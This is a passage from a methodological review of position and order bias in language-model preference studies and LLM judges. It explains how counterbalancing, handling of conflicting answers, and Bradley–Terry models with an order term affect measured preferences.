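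The same models compared résumés from men and women, and order had a larger effect than gender. With GPT-4o-mini, the candidate in the favoured slot won 92.8% of the time, while women won about 55% of the comparisons. The researchers had selected résumés of similar quality, so both effects could be larger than they would be in an ordinary set of applicants.

A strong order effect can also hide a gender bias. When GPT-4o-mini compared résumés from the second-best level, it picked the first candidate 40.6% of the time if that was the woman and only 6.2% if it was the man. Women won 67% of these comparisons overall. With the weakest résumés, it always picked the second candidate, so men and women each won half. An auditor who tested only the weakest résumés, in both orders, might wrongly conclude that the model had no gender preference.

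### How to tell them apart

The two readings predict different results as the model's preference between the options gets stronger. If the model picks the favoured slot because it is indifferent, the slot should stop mattering once the model has a preference. If the bias distorts preferences, it should also affect choices between options the model values unequally, until the preference is strong enough to outweigh it.

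For a slot bonus of b logits, Buchanan and Foster's score on identical portfolios equals 2 / (1 + e^b), so Qwen3-14B's score of 0.001 implies a bonus of about 7.6 logits. They estimate that one extra percentage point of expected return is worth about 0.63 logits to this model. If the bonus applied in full to unequal portfolios, it would be worth roughly 12 percentage points of return, in an experiment where returns ranged only from 2% to 18%.

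They conclude that it doesn't apply there, and that the models show position bias only when the portfolios are exactly the same. That conclusion is probably too strong, because their own summary refers to "nearly identical options". If it were right, it would strongly support the indifference reading. All 12 models also had perfect scores for preferring a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk, but the researchers had corrected those results for position by combining the two orders, so the scores can't show that position never changed an answer.

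The judging results hint at distortion in some cases, because the judges in *Tampered ML* usually identified the planted flaw even on pairs where their verdict changed with the order.

A cleaner experiment would use a series of pairs ranging from identical to very different and measure the log-odds of choosing a given option in each order. Half the sum of the two values gives the preference, and half the difference gives the position bias. If the model is indifferent when it picks the same position in both orders, its preference should stay near zero across those pairs, and the bias should fade once a preference appears. If the bias is instead distorting a real preference, the preference should change smoothly across those pairs while the bias persists.

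Existing data could provide another test. A model that is truly indifferent between X and Y, and between Y and Z, should also be indifferent between X and Z. Apparent indifference caused by a slot bonus need not follow this pattern, because two preference gaps that are each smaller than the bonus can add up to one that is larger.

Claude Sonnet 5's answers about its ideal self would be a good test case. If its preferences for the 32 qualities were evenly spaced, a bonus that locked 46% of the pairs would be worth about eight places in the ranking. The fifth quality would lock against the 13th, and the 13th against the 21st, yet the fifth would beat the 21st in both orders. If many triples follow this pattern, the locked pairs can't all be cases of strict indifference. Yazan has published the responses, so this could be checked without querying the model again.

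## How much preference an order effect can fake, and what counterbalancing leaves

Suppose a model has no preference among five items but picks whichever option comes first 70% of the time. A researcher lists the items and asks the model about every pair, always putting the item higher on the list first. The top item comes first in all four of its pairs, so it wins 70% of the time. The second item comes first in three pairs and second in one, so it wins (3 × 70% + 30%) / 4, or 60%. The other three win 50%, 40% and 30%. These win rates look like a preference ranking but only reproduce the order of the list.

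A longer list gives the same range. With N items and a first-slot rate of f, the item in place k wins

win rate = [(N − k) × f + (k − 1) × (1 − f)] / (N − 1)

If order bias alone determined the choices, an item's win rate would change in equal steps from f, the rate at which the model picks the first option, at the top of the list to 1 − f at the bottom. In the comparison of European parties described earlier, which used one fixed order, JEV picked the first party 46.6% of the time. If bias caused the whole shortfall from 50%, it would spread the parties' win rates from 46.6% at the start of the list to 53.4% at the end, a small difference unrelated to politics.

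### Why coherence checks miss it

If each pair is shown in list order and the model always picks the first slot, the five items win 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% and 0% of their pairs. These choices are transitive, meaning that whenever the model picks X over Y and Y over Z, it also picks X over Z. An item's place on the list works like a utility, because each item has one number and the item with the better number always wins. A test that checks only whether the choices fit a single ranking can't distinguish this order effect from a real preference.

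When pairs are shown in a fixed order, a stronger position bias makes a model look more coherent. For three items shown in list order, the chance of a cycle is f × (1 − f), where f is the rate at which the model picks the first slot. That chance is 25% for a model that chooses at random, 21% when f is 70%, 9% at 90% and zero at 100%.

Predicting held-out choices doesn't expose the order effect either. If the researcher hides a tenth of the pairs from a long list and fits utilities to the rest, the utilities will predict nearly all of the hidden choices. They fail only on pairs of items next to each other on the list, because those items have the same results against everything else. Repeating the questions would also show perfect stability, but reversing the list would reverse the whole ranking.

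Real models can make coherent choices and still have a severe position bias. In Buchanan and Foster's portfolio experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a perfect transitivity score, yet it put all its probability on one slot when the two portfolios were identical. Buchanan and Foster combined both orders before scoring transitivity, so the order in which the portfolios were listed did not produce the perfect score, but that score alone would not have revealed the bias.

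The first slot's advantage can also be measured as a price difference. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) asked models to recommend one of two products and raised the price of one in steps until the models chose it only half the time. When the products were identical and cost the same, the models nearly always chose the first. For models that respond strongly to price, a difference of 3.2% or less cancelled this advantage. It took 14.0% for GPT-4o mini and more than 80% for Nova Micro and Llama 3.1 8B, which hardly respond to price. A first-slot rate near 100% on identical products therefore doesn't show how large a preference the bias can fake.

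### Random order and both orders

A common precaution is to randomize the order of each pair. This cancels the bias on average, because every item is equally likely to come first. In any one study, though, some items will come first more often than others.

Take 32 items, the number in Yazan's study of the ideal self, and a model that always picks the first option. Each item has 31 match-ups and wins those in which it happens to come first, so its win rate has a standard deviation of

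√(0.5 × 0.5 / 31) = 0.09

or 9 percentage points. The luckiest of the 32 items would typically win about 69% of its match-ups and the unluckiest about 31%.

Asking each question ten times in the same random order doesn't reduce this spread for the always-first model. It gives the same answer every time, so its standard deviation stays at 9 points. For a model that answers at random, ten answers per pair would cut the standard deviation from 9 points to 2.8. A researcher who treats the 310 answers about an item as independent would get a confidence interval about a third as wide as it should be. Drawing a new random order for every repeat avoids this problem, and resampling whole pairs, as Yazan did, at least gives an interval of the right width.

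Randomising the order can still leave an imbalance by chance. Zamani and colleagues randomised the order of the two persuaders in each pair, but the correct answer came second in most of the pairs that their human annotators saw. The annotators' preference for the second option therefore partly reflects how often they were right, so it can't be used to measure their position bias.

Full counterbalancing removes the problem. If the researcher asks about every pair in both orders, the always-first model gives each item one win and one loss per pair, so every item ends up with exactly 50%. The table shows the win rates of 32 items under each design, for two models without preferences:

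| Design | First slot always wins | First slot wins 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| List order, one answer per pair | From 100% down to 0% | From about 70% down to about 30% |
| Random order, one answer per pair | 50% on average, standard deviation 9 points | 50% on average, standard deviation 9 points |
| Both orders, one answer in each | Exactly 50% | 50% on average, standard deviation 6 points |

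Yazan's study used both orders, and its average win rates ranged from 84.3% for honesty to 9.7% for pride. Neither of these models could plausibly produce that spread when both orders are used, so the top and bottom of the ranking must reflect something about the options.

### A neutral average without a neutral model

Counterbalancing prevents order bias from creating a false preference, but a balanced share of 50% may come from a model that rates both options equally or from one that ignores their content. In trials by Buecheler and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B picked the first product about 97% of the time. Its balanced share stayed close to 50% whatever sales message they added to a product, so they left Llama out of their comparisons between models.

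The audit by Mozo Quesada and colleagues contains an extreme case. In the stereotype test described earlier, which used 1,508 sentence pairs about social groups from a set called CrowS-Pairs, Qwen3.5-9B said yes almost every time. The table shows how often several models identified the stereotypical sentence in each order:

| Model | Stereotypical sentence first | Stereotypical sentence second | Average |
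|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.000 | 0.005 | 0.503 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.005 | 0.995 | 0.500 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning off | 0.353 | 0.939 | 0.646 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 0.826 | 0.807 | 0.816 |

An audit that used only one order could have reported that Qwen3.5-9B was nearly certain to identify the stereotype or nearly certain to miss it, depending on the order. The smaller Qwen model, which almost always said no, would have given the opposite results. Averaging the two orders corrects both errors, but the resulting averages of 0.503 and 0.500, which Mozo Quesada and colleagues call averaging artifacts, are not evidence that the models are neutral.

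With reasoning switched off, Qwen3.5-9B averaged 0.646, so the same network can distinguish the sentences to some extent. It also leaned the other way, towards answering no. Only gpt-oss-20B gave nearly the same result in both orders, so its average of 0.816 is much easier to trust.

Reversing the question would show whether Qwen3.5-9B favours the first sentence or the word "yes". If the researcher asks whether sentence 1 is *less* stereotypical instead of more, a model that always says yes will still say yes, while one that always picks the first sentence as more stereotypical will say no. The audit recommends reversing yes-or-no questions by default, as well as swapping the options.

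### How locked pairs shrink a preference

Most models fall between these extremes, with order deciding some pairs and content deciding the others. In a counterbalanced study, every order-locked pair gives each option one win. If order locks a share L of the pairs, and an option wins a share c of the rest, its measured win rate is

measured win rate = L/2 + (1 − L) × c

Subtracting one half from both sides gives

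measured win rate − 1/2 = (1 − L) × (c − 1/2)

Locking therefore shrinks every preference towards 50% in proportion to the share of locked pairs. An option that wins 80% of the pairs decided by content would show the following win rates:

| Share of locked pairs | Measured win rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 80% |
| 20% | 74% |
| 40% | 68% |
| 70% | 59% |

After counterbalancing, an order effect can pull a win rate toward 50%, but it can't make the losing option look like the winner. This matters when a researcher compares two win rates, because the model may choose the same position in both orders more often for one set of pairs than for the other.

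A balanced average may also describe neither order well. Buecheler and colleagues added the sentence "Only a few left in stock" to one of two matched products and measured how much more it could cost before GPT-4o chose it only half the time. It could cost 6.1% more when it came first and 0.9% more when it came second. The balanced figure, the price premium at which the average of the two choice rates crosses 50%, was 1.6%. This is well below the midpoint of 3.5% because the crossing point lies closer to the figure for the order in which choices change more steeply with price. An online shop that always lists the product first would see an effect almost four times the balanced figure.

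### A self-preference that came from locking

Laurito and colleagues (2025) found that a language model choosing between two descriptions of the same product, paper or film tends to favour the one written by a model over the one written by a person. They called this AI-AI bias. Five models served as both writers and choosers, and each chooser saw every pair in both orders. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed the data to find out whether models favour their own writing in particular.

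The published files for 27 runs record how often the chooser picked the first text. Position decided between 8% and 84% of a run's items, with a median of 40%. Leaving those items out changed the model-written text's share of wins by 14.5 percentage points on average and by as much as 42. Because the chooser answered only once in each order, some of the items that Żatuchin counts as decided by position must be noise.

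The results for Llama 3.1 70B on product descriptions show what this can do to a comparison:

| Who wrote the model text | Items decided by position | Wins for the model text, all answers | Wins for the model text, items decided by content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 72% | 63% | about 96% |
| Other models | 26% | 83% | about 95% |

From all the answers, Llama seems to like its own descriptions much less than those of other models, with a contrast of −0.195. On the items decided by content, the contrast is +0.019. The last column comes from the formula above, and its small gap matches Żatuchin's result. (Żatuchin describes 0.83 as the share for Llama's own texts before position pulled it down, but the contrast of −0.195 makes sense only if 0.83 is the share for the other models' texts.)

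Mixtral 8x22B showed the opposite pattern. It appeared to favour its own product descriptions by 0.121, but position decided 26% of the items with its own text and 58% of the others. On items decided by content, the difference was 0.002. A researcher who looked at only one of these models would have reported that it dislikes its own writing, in Llama's case, or prefers it, in Mixtral's.

These errors largely cancelled out over the four sets of results Żatuchin could check. The average contrast was −0.026 with all the answers and −0.025 with only the items decided by content. Żatuchin found no detectable preference for a model's own text, and position bias doesn't seem to have hidden one. It also doesn't undermine the original finding that these models favour model-written text. Locking pulls win rates towards 50%, so the raw shares probably understate that preference.

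### False differences between conditions

Many preference studies change the wording of a question and check whether the answers change. This is risky because new wording can also change how often the order decides the answer. Buchanan and Foster tried three wordings on pairs of identical portfolios. With the standard wording, Gemma 2 9B split its probability roughly 60 to 40 between the slots. With neutral synonyms, such as "select" instead of "choose", the split was about 91 to 9. Ministral 3 8B split about 96 to 4 with the standard wording, but 64 to 36 with a compact layout.

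The bias also depends on which pairs are compared. For Qwen3-8B, Buchanan and Foster estimated a lean towards the first option on one set of portfolio pairs and towards the second option on pairs drawn at random from the same range. Two conditions that use different options may therefore differ in the direction of the bias as well as its size.

Yazan's results show how hard it can be to interpret a change in a win rate. Claude Sonnet 5 had to choose which quality a future update should improve, either in itself or in another AI assistant. The model chose pride in 17.7% of pride's match-ups when the update was for itself and in 37.1% when it was for another assistant. Yazan reads this as one of several signs that models grant other assistants qualities that they rank low for themselves.

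The same scores could arise without any change in preference. Yazan counts a pair with conflicting answers as half a win for each quality, so 17.7% means 5.5 wins out of 31 and 37.1% means 11.5. If pride never won a pair in both orders in either version, it would score 5.5 with 11 conflicting pairs and 11.5 with 23. Sonnet would then have become more dependent on order when asked about another assistant, without a stronger preference for pride. This is plausible because its answers flipped on 46% of pairs overall.

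Locking alone is a much less plausible explanation for Gemma 4 31B, whose score for satisfaction with what it is rose from 8.1% to 41.9% when the question was about another assistant. For locking alone to cause this, the number of locked pairs would have had to rise from five to 26 out of 31, but Gemma flipped on only about 20% of pairs overall. Most of the increase is probably a real change in what Gemma chose.

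Locking can also exaggerate a change in preference. Honesty won 50.0% of Qwen3.8-27B's match-ups when improving one quality didn't worsen the other, and 77.4% when it did. At the model's overall flip rate of 44%, about 14 of honesty's 31 pairs would have been locked in the first version. If the model slightly favoured honesty in all of them, and chose it in both orders under the new wording, honesty would gain about 22 of the 27 points. The model might have paid more attention to the content once the choice involved a trade-off, rather than come to value honesty more relative to the other qualities.

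Yazan corrected for the number of comparisons, and all three changes remained statistically significant. They are therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but a significance test on win rates can't show whether a change came from preferences or from locking. Counting the locked pairs separately in each version would show which changes need rechecking.

The same problem affects comparisons between models. If two models each favour an option in 90% of the pairs they decide by content, but one locks on 19% of pairs and the other on 46%, their measured win rates will be about 82% and 72%, so the second model's preference would seem weaker.

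### What to do when the orders conflict

When a model picks different options in the two orders, a researcher can count the pair as a tie, drop it or report it separately. The best choice depends on why the answers conflict. The table applies the first two rules to three imaginary models that compare X with Y:

| Model | X wins twice | Y wins twice | Orders conflict | X's score, conflicts as ties | X's score, conflicts dropped |
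|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy: picks X in 80% of answers, whatever the order | 64% | 4% | 32% | 80% | 94% |
| Partly locked: prefers X on 80% of pairs, but order decides a random 40% of them | 48% | 12% | 40% | 68% | 80% |
| Mild and strong: prefers X slightly on 70% of pairs and Y strongly on 30%, and order overrides the slight preferences | 0% | 30% | 70% | 35% | 0% |

Counting conflicts as ties recovers the noisy model's 80% preference, because each conflict then counts as one win for each option. Dropping conflicts exaggerates the preference to 94%, because most of the model's picks of the less preferred option occur in conflicts and are dropped with them.

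For the partly locked model, counting conflicts as ties shrinks the measured preference, and dropping them restores it, but only because order decides a random sample of the pairs. In practice, order mostly decides close calls, so the remaining pairs are those on which the model has a strong preference. In the last row, the model prefers X on most pairs, but both rules make Y the winner, and dropping the conflicts makes the preference for Y look unanimous.

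*When the Judge Acts* shows the effect of keeping only prompts with consistent answers in a real judging task, although it used pools of images instead of pairs. When a Qwen model named only its first choice, it gave the same answer in every order on 46.0% of the 300 prompts. Its gain over picking at random was 0.047 on all the prompts and 0.123 on the ones where every order agreed. That implies a gain of about −0.02 on the remaining prompts, which is no better than chance. The higher figure is useful to someone who will act only on unanimous verdicts and send the other prompts to a person, but it isn't a corrected estimate of how well the judge performs in general.

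The selection problem also affects the reanalysis of AI-AI bias. Llama's contrast of +0.019 compares 28% of the items Llama described with 74% of the items other models described, and the two sets may contain different kinds of product. Since 28% of about 109 products is only about 30, a difference of 1.9 percentage points amounts to less than one item. The result shows that the apparent dislike could easily come from locking, but not how Llama would have chosen on the other 72% if order had no effect.

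Reporting the conflicts separately avoids guessing which option the model prefers in those pairs. If X wins in both orders on a share W of the pairs, and the orders conflict on a share L, then the model must favour X on a share between W and W + L. This assumes that consistent answers reflect real preferences, which is a safer assumption if the researcher has repeated each question. Counting conflicts as ties gives the midpoint of this range.

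For Llama's own descriptions, the range runs from about 27% to 99%. For those of other models, it runs from about 70% to 96%. The two ranges overlap so much that the data can't establish which descriptions Llama prefers. (If the locked pairs are cases of true indifference, as some researchers argue, then there is no hidden preference to find and the tie score is the right summary.)

For every condition it compares, a report should therefore give the score with conflicts counted as ties, the share of pairs each option won in both orders, and the share in which the model chose each slot both times. Researchers can also repeat the analysis without the conflicts. If a difference then disappears, as Llama's did, they shouldn't present it as a difference in preference. Fitting a term for order, the subject of the next section, can sometimes recover more information, but it requires assumptions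 about how the bias works.

### When little harm remains

Counterbalancing often leaves errors too small to matter, especially when preferences are strong and each option appears in many comparisons. Rahman and Salam (2026), in *CCD-Bench*, gave 17 models 2,182 everyday dilemmas, each with ten answers that reflect the values of different groups of cultures. They rotated the answers so each group's answer appeared equally often in every position. The models chose the Nordic answer 20.2% of the time and the Eastern European one 5.6% of the time.

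Some position bias remained, and it was stronger for the less popular answers. Based on the shares Rahman and Salam report, the models chose the Eastern European answer about 8.7% of the time when it came first and 3.6% when it came eighth. Even when it came first, they chose it far less often than they chose the Nordic answer on average. The conclusion about cultural preferences therefore holds for the models as a group, although pooling all 17 could hide larger, opposing biases in individual models.

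The best evidence that order effects do limited harm with two options comes from Denney and DiGiuseppe. In the interest-rate study, swapping the order changed the winner in 8.8% of JEV's pairs. But when they scored every answer once from the original order and once from the reversed order, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.982. If a model always picked the first option, the correlation would be −1, because every win would turn into a loss. This comparison would have exposed a model with no preferences, which a test of transitivity or held-out prediction would not.

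The flips did little damage because most were between answers of nearly equal quality, where a flip barely changes either score. Each answer also faced 20 randomly chosen opponents, so the remaining errors partly averaged out.

A correlation of 0.982 still means that a typical answer's score moves by about 0.19 standard deviations when the order changes. That hardly matters for comparing large groups. In the debt-ceiling study, Denney and DiGiuseppe compared groups of about 500 people and found a difference of 0.256 standard deviations in how uncertain their answers were. If scores there moved by similar amounts, independently of group, that difference would change by only about 0.01. But a shift of 0.19 could easily reverse the result when a researcher wants to know which of two people gave the better answer.

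## Estimating the order effect and subtracting it

Counterbalancing cancels the order effect without measuring it. A researcher can instead estimate the effect and remove it from the scores. This helps most when the bias is large or when most of the data come from one order, but it requires assumptions about how the bias works.

### A Bradley–Terry model with a term for order

The extended model adds a single number, b, for the order effect to the ordinary Bradley–Terry score difference, written here as s_i − s_j:

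log-odds of choosing i over j = s_i − s_j + ab

Here a is +1 if i comes first and −1 if i comes second, so a positive b means primacy and a negative b means recency. *DIAL* fits this model separately to 21 model judges and traces it to a 1977 paper by Davidson and Beaver.

Suppose the score gap is 1 and b is 2. When i comes first, the log-odds are 3 and the model chooses i 95% of the time. When i comes second, the log-odds are −1 and the share falls to 27%. The two shares average 61%. Dropping the order term leaves log-odds of 1, which gives a corrected estimate that the model would choose i 73% of the time if order had no effect.

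With only the two shares, a researcher can calculate the score gap as half the sum of their log-odds and the bias, b, as half the difference. In a larger study, software fits the scores and b to all the answers at once. If the first option is always labeled A, b measures slot and label bias combined.

The model can also allow for ties. For the advertisement comparisons described earlier, Ai and colleagues gave each of the three possible verdicts a weight, and a verdict's probability is its share of the total. If the two versions have strengths v_A and v_B, and A comes first, the weights are

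A wins: v_A × e^δ

B wins: v_B

tie: ν × √(v_A × v_B × e^δ)

The order effect δ plays the same role as b, and ν sets how readily the judge calls a tie. If A and B both have a strength of 1, δ is 0.5 and ν is 1, then A wins 42% of comparisons, B wins 25% and 33% are ties. Ties are most likely when B is just good enough to make up for coming second, so an order effect also changes which pairs end in a tie. *DIAL* leaves out ties, about 7% of its judgments, and acknowledges that they may carry information about position.

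### Why averaged probabilities don't fit one set of scores

Take three items, X, Y and Z, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, and keep b at 2:

| Comparison | Score gap | Average of the two orders | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| X over Y | 1 | 61% | 73% |
| Y over Z | 1 | 61% | 73% |
| X over Z | 2 | 74% | 88% |

In a Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds for X over Z must equal the log-odds for X over Y plus those for Y over Z. The corrected probabilities meet this condition, since their log-odds are 1, 1 and 2. The averaged probabilities do not, because their first two log-odds are 0.45 each, which add up to 0.90, and the third is 1.05. Scores that matched the first two rows would predict 71% for X over Z instead of 74%.

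The mismatch arises because averaging shrinks small gaps proportionally more than large ones. In log-odds, it cuts the gap of 1 by 55% and the gap of 2 by 47%. *DIAL* proves that if b isn't zero and the data include all three pairs from some trio of items, almost no set of true scores produces averages that a single set of Bradley–Terry scores can match.

Averaging often does little practical harm, because under this model it never changes which option is ahead. But like order-locked pairs, it makes the same preference look weaker in a more biased condition. For example, a score gap of 1 gives an average of 72% if b is 0.5 and 61% if b is 2.

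### When the data can separate bias from preference

A researcher can estimate b only if the design distinguishes it from the scores. Under the exact rule in *DIAL*, the comparisons must connect all the items, directly or through other items, and at least one loop of comparisons must have a nonzero order sum.

The order sum of a loop of comparisons is the number of steps from the first-listed item to the second-listed one, minus the number of steps the other way. Adding the log-odds round the loop leaves b times the order sum, because each item's score enters once with a plus and once with a minus and so cancels.

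Here are three designs for the items X, Y and Z, again with scores of 2, 1 and 0 and a b of 2. In each row, the log-odds are for the item that the step leaves:

| Design | Order sum | Log-odds round the loop | Estimate of b |
|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y in both orders | 1 + 1 = 2 | 3 + 1 = 4 | 4 / 2 = 2 |
| X before Y, Y before Z, Z before X | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | 3 + 3 + 0 = 6 | 6 / 3 = 2 |
| X before Y, Y before Z, X before Z | 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 | 3 + 3 − 4 = 2 | 2 / 1 = 2 |

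The last two designs show each pair in only one order, yet they still reveal the bias. The last row uses the plain list order that produced a false ranking in the previous section. Fitting the extended model to those answers, 70% of which chose the first slot, would correctly give equal scores and a b of 0.85.

That result holds only if the log-odds add up as the formula says. A model with no order bias might pick X over Y and Y over Z 73% of the time each, but X over Z 82% of the time instead of the expected 88%. The log-odds are 1, 1 and 1.5, so the list-order design gives b = 1 + 1 − 1.5 = 0.5. The researcher would find a bias that doesn't exist and subtract half of the model's preference for X over Y. Asking about a pair in both orders avoids this problem, because the bias then shows up as a difference between two answers about the same options.

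Some designs can't separate the order effect from a difference in quality. Suppose a company compares answers from its new and old systems and always lists the new system's answer first. Raising every new answer's score by 1 and lowering the order effect b by 1 would leave all the predicted probabilities unchanged, so more data of the same kind can't show whether the new system is better or the judge just favours the first slot. Swapping the order of even a few pairs makes b estimable, although a precise estimate takes more swapped pairs.

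A good design doesn't guarantee a usable estimate. If a model always picks the first option, the best-fitting b is infinite and the scores are undetermined. A very large finite bias is nearly as bad. Buchanan and Foster's results implied a slot bonus of about 7.6 logits for Qwen3-14B on identical portfolios. If the same bonus applied to a pair with a score gap of 1, the better option would win from the second slot only about once in 740 answers. Reading the answer probabilities directly would avoid waiting for these rare answers.

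### Position is easier to correct than length

Judges may also favour long answers, but Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* that ordinary comparisons can't reveal this bias as they can the order effect. Swapping a pair changes each answer's slot but not its length, so a bias towards long answers has exactly the same effect as higher scores for those answers. In 48 sets of comparisons, the largest with 6,320 judgments, the data carried no information about the length bias when the researchers gave each answer its own score. The bias became measurable when they treated a short and a long version of the same content as equally good.

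The order effect doesn't have this problem, and Xu and colleagues estimated it for 15 judges. Each judge compared every pair in sets of 30 answers, in both orders. The table converts some of the estimates into the chance of choosing the first of two equally good answers:

| Judge | b | Chance of choosing the first |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-chat | −2.40 | 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | −1.30 | 21% |
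| GPT-4o mini | −0.84 | 30% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.01 | 50% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.05 | 51% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.95 | 72% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.36 | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.42 | 81% |

Some of these estimates come from very few sets, and the one for Opus 4.8 comes from a single set. Still, the judges clearly differ in the size and direction of the bias, so a correction estimated on one model shouldn't be used on another.

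GPT-5.1, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 also identified the five best answers in every set without correction. The design was balanced, and only the five best answers had no errors. A large b therefore does little harm to a ranking when every pair appears in both orders and the differences in quality are clear.

### What the correction achieves with unbalanced data

The correction is most useful when the orders are unbalanced, and *DIAL* tests this case directly. Its 21 judges compared chatbot answers from three collections that also contain human verdicts. The researchers requested each comparison in both orders and collected 410,164 judgments in total.

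The researchers then deliberately unbalanced the data. For five judges especially sensitive to order, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Mistral Small 3.2, they kept every judgment made in one order and only 5% of the swapped ones. They fitted several models to the remaining judgments and measured how well each predicted held-out human verdicts. The predictions of a simple Bradley–Terry fit that pooled the judges and ignored order got markedly worse, while fits with an order term for each judge stayed stable on all three collections.

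Another test added eight artificial judges that picked the first answer 90% of the time regardless of its content. The pooled fit got worse again, as did a version of *DIAL* without the order terms, but the versions with order terms performed about as well as before.

The artificial judges were a fairly easy test because their bias was constant, as the model assumes. The results on real judges are more informative, but they measure agreement with people after a further step adjusts the scores using human verdicts, so they don't directly show how well the method recovers a judge's own preferences.

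In a simulation, researchers can measure an estimate's error because they know the true values. In one, four simulated judges compared ten items, and one item of each pair came first 75% of the time. With 20,000 comparisons, the typical error in b was 0.039, compared with 0.68 for methods that assumed no order effect.

### PriDe: estimating the bias from a sample

Zheng and colleagues developed a similar correction for multiple-choice questions in 2023. Their method, PriDe, estimates how much probability a model gives each letter regardless of the option beside it, and then divides that out. It works as follows for questions with four options:

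1. Take a small sample of the questions, such as 5%.
2. Ask each sampled question four times, rotating the options so that each one appears once beside every letter.
3. For each letter, average the logarithm of its probability over the four versions. Every option has now contributed once to every letter, so any remaining difference between the letters comes from the bias.
4. Convert these averages into probabilities that add up to 1, and average them over the sampled questions. The result is the model's prior for the letters.
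5. Ask each remaining question once. Divide each letter's probability by its prior, and rescale the results so that they add up to 1.

Because each letter stays in its usual place, the prior contains slot bias as well as label bias.

With two options, PriDe amounts to estimating b on a sample of questions and subtracting it on the rest. If b is 2, the prior is 88% for A and 12% for B. Suppose the model gives A a probability of 80% on a new question. Dividing each option's probability by its prior and rescaling so that the two sum to 100% lowers A to 35%, so the corrected answer is B.

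PriDe's main attraction was that it needed fewer model calls. Rotating the options of every four-option question takes four times as many calls as asking each question once, whereas PriDe with a 5% sample takes 1.15 times as many. The reduction is smaller for pairs, where asking every question in both orders only doubles the calls.

Across the 20 models in the 2023 study, subtracting an order effect estimated from a 5% sample of questions reduced the imbalance score on ARC by an average of 5.6 points, from about 11, and raised accuracy by 1.3 points. Rotating the answer options in every question reduced the imbalance by 8.6 points and raised accuracy by 5.7, though some of that gain probably came from combining four answers to each question.

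On MMLU, the correction cut gpt-3.5-turbo's imbalance from 5.5 to 2.8 but raised Llama-2-70B's from 4.1 to 5.7. Priors estimated on one subject worked reasonably well on others, though accuracy fell slightly when the subjects were very different.

### When the bias isn't constant

The basic order-effect model assumes that b is the same for every pair a model judges, and PriDe applies one average prior to all the questions outside its sample. Zheng and colleagues found that the prior was nearly the same whether they estimated it from 2% or 20% of the questions. This shows that the average is stable, but the bias could still vary widely from question to question.

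Subtracting an average order effect can make the bias worse for some pairs, as Yin and colleagues' colour test shows. GPT-4o-mini's first-slot rate there fell from 98% for the best colours to 21% for the worst. If the colours within each pair were equally liked, the average bias over the four quality levels would be about 0.96 in log-odds. Subtracting that from every pair would leave first-slot rates of 95% for the best colours, which is hardly an improvement, and 9% for the worst, which is a stronger bias than before.

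Asking about each pair in both orders protects against bias that varies from pair to pair. The average of the two log-odds gives the preference as long as each pair's bias is equally strong in both orders. Assuming a constant b is therefore riskiest when the orders are unbalanced, which is also when a correction is most useful.

*DIAL* includes a simulation in which the bias varies from pair to pair. As the standard deviation of the bias rose from 0 to 1, the rank correlation between the estimated and true scores fell from 0.978 to 0.932. This loss is modest, but the variation was random, and bias that changes systematically with quality could distort the scores more.

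To allow for such a pattern, a researcher can add an interaction term:

log-odds of choosing i over j = s_i − s_j + a(b + cq)

Here q is the average quality of the two options minus the average over all pairs. If c is positive, the first slot's advantage grows as the options get better, and if c is zero, the bias doesn't depend on quality.

Estimating c requires pairs at every quality level, with a large share of them shown in both orders. If the high-quality pairs appear in only one order, it is hard to tell a change in bias from a preference for the options that happened to come first.

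The researcher also needs a measure of quality that is comparable across levels. Bradley–Terry scores provide one only if some comparisons link the levels. If the model compares good options only with good ones and poor options only with poor ones, the scores can't show how far apart the two groups are. Separate ratings, such as human scores from 1 to 10, would solve this.

The precision of b also depends on the number of answers. For nearly even pairs, b has a standard error of about 2/√N when N independent answers are split equally between the orders. With 800 answers on good pairs and 800 on poor ones, the difference in bias has a standard error of about 0.1, so a difference of 0.3 would usually be detectable.

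Those answers should come from many pairs. If each pair has its own bias, repeated answers about one pair give little information about the bias in other pairs. *DIAL* therefore groups all of a judge's answers about a pair when it calculates uncertainty.

### Randomising the letters as well

For each pair of items, Chawla and colleagues drew two different letters at random from the whole alphabet, so the first item might be labelled Q and the second C. They asked about each pair in both orders, with four versions of the prompt. This design ties no letter to a slot, so an order term fitted to the answers would measure slot bias alone.

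The published procedure draws the letters once per pair, and each item keeps its letter when the order changes. If the model prefers Q to C, the item labelled Q benefits in both orders, so the label bias doesn't average out within the pair. Xu and colleagues found the same problem with length. With 50 items, each item has 49 opponents and gets a new letter for almost every one, so the label bias largely averages out of its overall win rate.

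This matters for the excess of cycles that the study found. If a model liked three items equally, the letters could push each pair in a random direction, and a quarter of such trios would form a cycle. More samples with the same letters wouldn't remove it. (The paper also describes the letters as sampled "at inference time", which may mean a new draw for every prompt. Label bias would then average out within each pair as well.)

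The excess remained when Chawla and colleagues held the order fixed, but that doesn't rule out order bias. Suppose a model gives X, Y and Z scores of 0, 0.75 and 1.5, with a b of 1, and the researcher always shows them in list order:

| Pair | Log-odds for the first item | Usual winner |
|---|---|---|
| X before Y | 0 − 0.75 + 1 = 0.25 | X |
| Y before Z | 0.75 − 1.5 + 1 = 0.25 | Y |
| X before Z | 0 − 1.5 + 1 = −0.5 | Z |

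Holding the order fixed keeps the bias in the data, where it can create cycles. For example, X can beat Y, Y beat Z and Z beat X, although the model consistently prefers Z to Y and Y to X. Averaging the two orders, which Chawla and colleagues also describe, is a better check because a constant order bias can't create cycles in the averages. One can also add an order term to the single-ranking model and test whether more cycles remain than it predicts.

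A new study could avoid the label problem by drawing fresh letters for every prompt. It could instead keep one pair of letters and use the four prompts described earlier to measure the label bias as well.

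## Reducing the bias in the model: reasoning, training and order-invariant designs

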